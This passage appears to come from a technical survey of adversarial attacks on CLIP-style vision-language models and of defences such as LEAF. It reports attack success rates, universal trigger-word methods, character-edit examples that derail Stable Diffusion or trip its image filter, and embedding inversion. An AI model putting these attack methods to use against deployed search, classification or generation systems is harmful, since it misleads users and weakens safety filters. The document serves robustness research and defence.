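| No word dropped in stage 2 | 63.5% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Third stage kept | 62.7% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Standard image optimisation | 59.4% | 50.7% | 55.1% |
| SA-AET (earlier attack) | 54.7% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

SA-AET, from 2025, was the best of the earlier attacks in the comparison. SimVLA's success rate was 8.01 to 14.71 points higher than SA-AET's across all twelve pairings of a surrogate model with a different target model, and SimVLA took about 36% as long. Both attacks could change one word of the caption and shift each colour value in the image by up to 2/255.

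Choosing the word by its effect on the picture match helped most on CLIP, adding 7 to 11 points, compared with about 3 on TCL. The word chosen this way will often be the name of the main object. Replacing that word is also the easiest way to make a caption false, so some of SimVLA's gain may come from captions that no longer describe their pictures rather than from a better way of finding errors.

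Removing the third stage also helped SGA, raising its success on CLIP-ViT from 32.4% to 35.7%. The third stage lowered the similarity between caption and picture on ALBEF, as intended, but Ren and colleagues conclude that this fits the attack too closely to the surrogate. One likely reason is that the third stage chooses a word to clash with the altered picture, and the alterations distort only ALBEF's representation of that picture. Removing the stage had a less clear benefit for SA-AET, which improved slightly on CLIP-ViT but lost 1.7 points on TCL.

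Other tests confirm that word changes matter more on CLIP and image changes matter more on TCL. Halving the limit on image changes lowered SimVLA's success rate by 17 points on TCL but only 5 on CLIP-ViT. Raising the limit on replaced words from one to two increased the success rate on CLIP-ViT to 69.3%, and raising it to five increased the rate to 93.9%. The captions average about eleven words, so a caption with five replaced words is unlikely to still describe its picture.

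Ren and colleagues also attacked TeCoA and FARE, two models trained against adversarial images. SimVLA succeeded on 64.6% of pictures with TeCoA and 52.2% with FARE. These rates may not be comparable with the 52.5% for ordinary CLIP-ViT, because they may count all 1,000 test pictures, including those the models got wrong before the attack. The TeCoA and FARE rates are all exact multiples of a tenth of a percentage point, as they would be with a count over 1,000 pictures.

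### Asking language models whether the caption fits

Ren and colleagues also gave their altered pairs, which they generated using ALBEF, to multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. They asked each model whether the caption matched the picture, telling it to overlook minor details and answer "mismatch" only if a main object or key attribute was clearly missing or contradicted. They counted each "mismatch" as a successful attack. The figures for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cover the first 1,000 pairs.

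| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 66.6% | 47.4% | 41.0% |
| SA-AET | 51.4% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| SimVLA | 70.6% | 49.5% | 45.2% |

If an edit has made the caption false, "mismatch" is the right answer. Ren and colleagues also give no figures for unaltered pairs, so we can't tell how often the models reject correct captions. These rates therefore don't establish that the attack transfers to language models.

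They may be more useful as a rough check of whether the edited captions are still valid. If the small image changes did not mislead GPT-5.5, its answers suggest that about 45% of SimVLA's captions and 41% of SGA's no longer fit their pictures, compared with 19% of SA-AET's. SA-AET transferred better than SGA to all three retrieval models in the table above, so its lower rate suggests that GPT-5.5 was responding mainly to the captions' wording.

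False captions can't explain all of CLIP's failures, however. In text-to-image retrieval, SA-AET's pairs succeeded against CLIP-ViT on 50.5% of the captions that the model had originally handled correctly, far more than the share GPT-5.5 rejected. GPT-5.5 must therefore have accepted many of the edited captions, and some of the failures are probably real errors by CLIP. Others may occur because the edit made the caption vaguer. If "boy" becomes "person", the caption is still true but may fit several other pictures just as well.

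Yu and colleagues also tested language models, but they asked the models to describe altered pictures and did not use the edited captions. They report a 67.5% success rate on GPT-4o. They counted an attack as a success if the description's similarity to the picture fell below the average for unaltered pictures, but many descriptions of unaltered pictures would also fall below that average.

### One trigger word for every caption

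All of these attacks need a new search for each caption. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) instead look for words that do damage in almost any caption. These words resemble the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, but they replace a word in the caption rather than being added to it.

The method, called HRA, takes its trigger words from the training captions. It masks each word and measures how far this moves the caption's embedding from those of the original caption and the picture. The words with the largest effect in each caption become candidates. HRA then puts these candidates into other captions at random, adds up the changes they cause and keeps the highest-ranked words. It also learns a single image perturbation that an attacker can add to any picture.

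An earlier universal attack computed an ideal adversarial embedding and then searched for a real word close to it, but the nearest word could be a poor match. HRA avoids this by testing real words from the start.

At test time, one version of HRA replaces a random word in the caption with a trigger, and the other replaces the most important word. The first version needs no model once the triggers are known. Neither tries to preserve the caption's meaning, because the same trigger has to work in captions on unrelated subjects. Replacing the most important word does damage no matter which word takes its place, so the natural baseline for a trigger is a random word in the same position.

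## Training CLIP's text encoder to withstand character edits

Many systems that connect words with pictures use the same few text encoders, and CLIP's is the most common. Search engines use it to embed queries, and zero-shot image classifiers use it to embed label names. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from the output of the text encoder in ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, and its successor SDXL uses that encoder alongside a larger one. Developers also use CLIP to filter training data and detect sexual images. An attacker can download the encoder, use it to find harmful edits, and try them on any of these systems. A single encoder that resists such edits could protect all of them.

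Earlier defences for CLIP mostly trained the image encoder. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the text encoder to resist character edits. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), applies FARE's approach to text. FARE is one of the two image-trained models that Ren and colleagues attacked with SimVLA.

### Keeping the embedding in place

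LEAF starts with a copy of CLIP's text encoder and trains the copy on captions, without any pictures. Let f₀ be the original encoder, f the copy, S a caption and S′ an altered version within k character edits of S. Training adjusts f to

minimise Σ max ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²,

where the sum runs over the captions and the maximum over all permitted versions S′ of each one. The original encoder never changes and always receives the clean caption. If S is "a brown dog", the new encoder should place "a br0wn dog" close to where the old encoder placed "a brown dog".

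Image encoders and picture generators are trained to work with the original text encoder's embeddings. LEAF keeps the new encoder's embeddings close to the originals, so a developer can swap the text encoder without retraining the rest of the system. The published models load like any other CLIP model. Using the original embeddings as a fixed target also prevents the encoder from resisting edits by giving every caption the same embedding, which would make it useless.

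### A search fast enough for training

The objective requires the most harmful edit of every caption, again and again as the encoder changes. Charmer could supply these edits, but it makes more queries for longer texts and took about two minutes to attack a batch of 128. LEAF's own attack keeps Charmer's two steps but tries a fixed number of random candidates, ρ, in each:

1. It puts a blank in each of ρ random positions in turn and keeps the position where the blank moves the embedding furthest from its target.
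2. It puts ρ random characters in that position, one at a time, and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.

For "A stop sign", the first step might try "A st p sign" and "A stop si gn". If "A st p sign" does more damage, the second step tries versions like "A st8p sign" and "A stqp sign".

With ρ set to 50, the attack tests 100 altered captions for each edit, regardless of caption length. Charmer would test 101 + 20 × 71 = 1,521 for a 50-character caption and a 70-symbol alphabet. The fixed number also makes it easy to process a batch together, and a batch of 128 captions produces 128 × 50 = 6,400 altered captions in each step.

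To check that the shortcut doesn't weaken the defence, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP with each attack for one pass through the captions. They tested each model on AG's News against Charmer with one edit.

| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.2 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.2 | 76.4% | 60.2% |
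| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.2 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.8 | 76.9% | 58.3% |

LEAF with 50 candidates was about 37 times as fast as the full Charmer attack, and training with it gave almost the same protection. This speed made it practical to train much larger text encoders on one GPU, with 30 passes over 80,000 captions.

### No new English words

A single letter can change what a caption describes. When allowed any two edits, Charmer turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". In *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024) had proposed a rule much like HotFlip's, under which an edit may not create a new English word. LEAF uses the same rule in training.

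The rule let through "grads" for "grass" and "smurf" for "surf" because the dictionary it depends on lists neither "grads" nor "smurf". The published check is stricter than the rule in one way, since it accepts an edit only if the caption ends up with fewer English words than before. It therefore rejects even a harmless typo in a brand name that the dictionary doesn't list.

The rule matters even more in training than in testing. Without it, LEAF would pull the embedding of "a photo of a beer" towards the original embedding of "a photo of a bear", making the two captions harder to tell apart. This is a particular problem for image classification, which relies on the embeddings of the label names. For example, ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has separate classes for "crane" and "crate".

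Before LEAF training, a ViT-L/14 model with FARE's image encoder labelled 74.7% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. After training against one-edit attacks, it labelled 72.6% correctly with the rule and 65.5% without it. After training against two-edit attacks, it labelled 70.5% correctly with the rule and 53.3% without it. The image encoder did not change, so the whole loss came from the text encoder. Accuracy on photographs that an attacker had altered was also lower without the rule, at 42.0% compared with 46.0% after one-edit training. In the ten ImageNet classes the researchers examined, stronger training attacks without the rule moved the embeddings of the class names closer together.

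Leaving out the rule made the encoder slightly more resistant to text attacks, raising accuracy on AG's News under one edit from 63.2% to 66.3%. However, it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 7 points.

### Classification under a single edit

CLIP can classify text as well as pictures. In the main AG's News test, it compared each article's embedding with those of pictures representing the four topics and assigned the topic of the most similar picture. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 with standard encoders and with robust ones, which were trained to resist attacks. The attacker could shift each colour value in a photograph by up to 2/255 of its range, or make one character edit to an article.

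| Robust encoders | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | AG's News: clean | AG's News: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Training only one of CLIP's encoders gave almost no protection against attacks on the other's input. Among models with a robust image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, and the share of correct answers that one edit made wrong fell from about 43% to 19%. Charmer searched for its edits on the trained encoder, so these figures account for an attacker who has downloaded it.

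On 100 AG's News texts, the researchers tried every possible single edit and measured how far the embedding could move. LEAF training also reduced the largest movement in this test, so the improvement doesn't depend on Charmer missing the worst edits. They report the effect on embeddings, not accuracy, so the result doesn't guarantee correct labels.

The robust model is still vulnerable on other tasks. On SST-2, a single edit lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 23.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The standard model fell to 6.8%. After adversarial training on the same dataset, BERT kept about 69% accuracy under one-edit attacks, but BERT had learned the task from labelled examples and CLIP had not. On Yelp reviews, LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 21.0% to 43.8%.

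Robust training probably reduces accuracy on clean pictures by more than the drop measured on ImageNet. Across 13 other image datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 71.6% with two standard encoders to 66.3% with two robust ones. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, it fell from 63.4% to 28.7%. These tests changed both encoders at once, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the text encoder.

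### Random edits in training

If ρ is 1, LEAF's attack has nothing to choose between and simply makes a random edit. Varying ρ therefore shows how much the search contributes. These are the results for ViT-L/14 with a robust image encoder and the no-new-word rule:

| Candidates per step (ρ) | AG's News under one edit | Gain in points | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LEAF training | 44.5% | – | 74.7% |
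| 1 (random edits) | 54.4% | 9.9 | 74.7% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 14.1 | 74.8% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 15.4 | 74.8% |
| 20 | 60.7% | 16.2 | 73.6% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 18.7 | 72.6% |

Training on random edits produced more than half of the full gain without lowering image accuracy, whereas in the HotFlip experiment it barely helped. One likely reason is that the attacker here could make only one edit, while HotFlip could change a tenth of an article's characters and so combine edits in ways that random training would rarely produce.

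The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of random edits, because LEAF restores the unedited caption when an edit breaks the no-new-word rule. A search over 50 candidates nearly always finds at least one valid edit, but a random edit is a single candidate, so some captions go into training unchanged. Without the rule, random edits gained 13.1 points and searched edits gained 21.8.

Ten candidates per step gave more than four fifths of the full gain without reducing ImageNet accuracy. The researchers chose 50 for their released models, which favours resistance to attack over accuracy on clean images. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably choose ten.

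### Edited search queries

To test retrieval, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to edit 1,000 COCO captions that served as search queries. The attack moved each query's embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid", without creating new English words. The table gives Recall@1, averaged over three such sentences. The robust models use robust encoders for both text and images.

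| Model | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, standard | 49.11 | 37.31 | 30.66 |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 48.71 | 45.06 | 40.22 |
| ViT-H/14, standard | 58.64 | 47.81 | 39.26 |
| ViT-H/14, robust | 56.80 | 52.97 | 49.31 |
| ViT-g/14, standard | 60.64 | 47.93 | 37.51 |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 55.98 | 52.30 | 48.71 |

Editing two characters made standard ViT-L/14 lose more than a third of its correct first results, a drop of 18.5 points. Robust training reduced the drop to 8.5 points and lowered performance on clean queries by only 0.4 points. A search engine would benefit from the robust model even if only one query in 20 contained an edit found by the attack's search.

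The case for the largest model, ViT-g/14, is weaker. It lost 4.7 points on clean queries, and the robust version would do better overall only if more than half of all queries were one-edit attacks. Its image encoder may be part of the reason, because the researchers trained it with smaller batches than the others.

Training on random edits again produced much of the improvement. In a more detailed test of ViT-L/14 with two edits, Recall@1 averaged 30.5 for the standard model, 36.3 after training on random edits and 40.2 after training with 50 candidates. Results for the three target sentences varied by several points, and more candidates didn't always help. A stronger attack may also exist, since moving a query towards a particular sentence is harder than moving it away from its own meaning.

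### Generated pictures

Character attacks on image generators predate LEAF. According to *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Zhuang and colleagues were among the first to show that changing five characters could greatly alter the image. *Character as Pixels* (2023) describes an attack that targets one detail, for example turning a brown dog white by changing "brown" to "br0wn".

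The LEAF experiments followed Zhuang and colleagues in attacking only the text encoder. Charmer searched for edits that made the caption's embedding as different as possible from the original, again without introducing new English words. The attacker doesn't have to run the generator, which saves a great deal of computation. For SDXL, the search used both text encoders, and the defence replaced both with LEAF versions.

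The researchers then measured how well each picture matched the original caption, using the CLIPScore from a separate, smaller CLIP model. CLIPScore is based on cosine similarity, and higher is better. These are the averages for COCO captions:

| Edits | SDXL, standard | SDXL, LEAF | SD 1.5, standard | SD 1.5, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.90 | 31.80 | 31.50 | 31.00 |
| 1 | 28.33 | 29.37 | 27.53 | 27.96 |
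| 2 | 24.65 | 27.14 | 22.96 | 25.23 |
| 4 | 19.07 | 22.45 | 17.42 | 20.25 |

With two character edits, SDXL lost 7.3 points using its standard encoders and 4.7 using LEAF's, so LEAF prevented about a third of the loss. LEAF improved the embeddings more than the images, since the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited captions fell to 0.48 with the standard encoders but only to 0.76 with LEAF's.

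In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF made little difference against a single edit. On Flickr30K captions, its CLIPScore was slightly lower than the standard encoder's (30.37 versus 30.72) because its protection against the edit was too small to offset its slightly worse performance on clean captions.

With the standard encoder, some edited captions produced pictures of a completely different subject. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer when given "A big burly griezly bear is show with g?rass in the background", which a person can still read easily. Edits found by search also caused the generator's filter for unsuitable images to flag more pictures, although the original captions were harmless. With two edits, the filter flagged 2.16% of pictures made with the standard encoder and 0.62% of those made with LEAF. For clean captions, it flagged about half a percent with either encoder.

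Robust training also made captions easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. The researchers started from random tokens and searched for a text whose embedding matched that of a hidden caption. They recovered 34.4% of the caption's words with the standard ViT-L/14 and 46.4% with the robust version, usually in the wrong order. They present this as a sign that the robust encoder is easier to interpret, but it could also make stored embeddings of private text easier to decode.

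### Paraphrases, word swaps and joint attacks

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested LEAF's ViT-H/14 model on more ordinary changes because the symbols and digits used in character attacks are, they note, unlike what people usually type. They used 190 video-search queries and about a million still frames from a video collection. They changed capitals, punctuation and letters, reduced queries to keywords, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased whole queries. For each change, they compared the frame rankings before and after, giving more weight to the top results.

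Tran and Rossetto tested seven models, and LEAF's was among the most stable. Its rankings changed comparatively little after typos and punctuation changes, but considerably after paraphrases, synonyms and keyword queries. A keyword query leaves out part of the original request, so its ranking should change somewhat. Tran and Rossetto measured agreement between rankings and did not count how many relevant frames each one found, so their results don't show whether the changed rankings were worse.

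They also measured brittleness, their term for how much the ranking changes relative to how far the query's embedding moves. A query is brittle if a tiny movement reorders many results. Across the models, the most trivial edits, such as adding a full stop, produced the highest brittleness. LEAF's model and one with a large language model as its text encoder had the lowest scores, but neither was completely unaffected by such edits. LEAF trains the encoder to move embeddings less, but even a very small movement can reorder frames with nearly equal scores.

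LEAF's developers did not test word-level attacks, because word swaps so often change the meaning. Training on such swaps would bring back the problem of "bear" and "beer". If an attack replaced "dog" with "cat", LEAF's objective would teach the encoder to treat the two captions alike. Checking words against a dictionary wouldn't prevent this, since every replacement is a real word, so the training would need a reliable test of whether two captions mean the same thing.

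They also trained the text and image encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter a caption and its picture together. Such attacks are common in research on image-text models, from Co-Attack in 2022 to *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026), which limits both the change to the picture and the number of replaced tokens. A pair of encoders that withstands each kind of change alone could still fail when small shifts in the text and image embeddings add up.

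Newer defences have mostly returned to the image encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both train only that encoder. The second paper includes the tests missing from the LEAF experiments, using BERT-Attack on captions alone and Co-Attack on captions and pictures together. Its method beat the best competitor on all six measures for CLIP on Flickr30K, but by at most 2.8%. A large gain against caption attacks would have been surprising, because training the image encoder can't stop an edited caption from moving the text embedding. No attack designed for LEAF's encoders seems to have appeared by late 2026, and their resistance to word swaps and joint attacks remains unmeasured.
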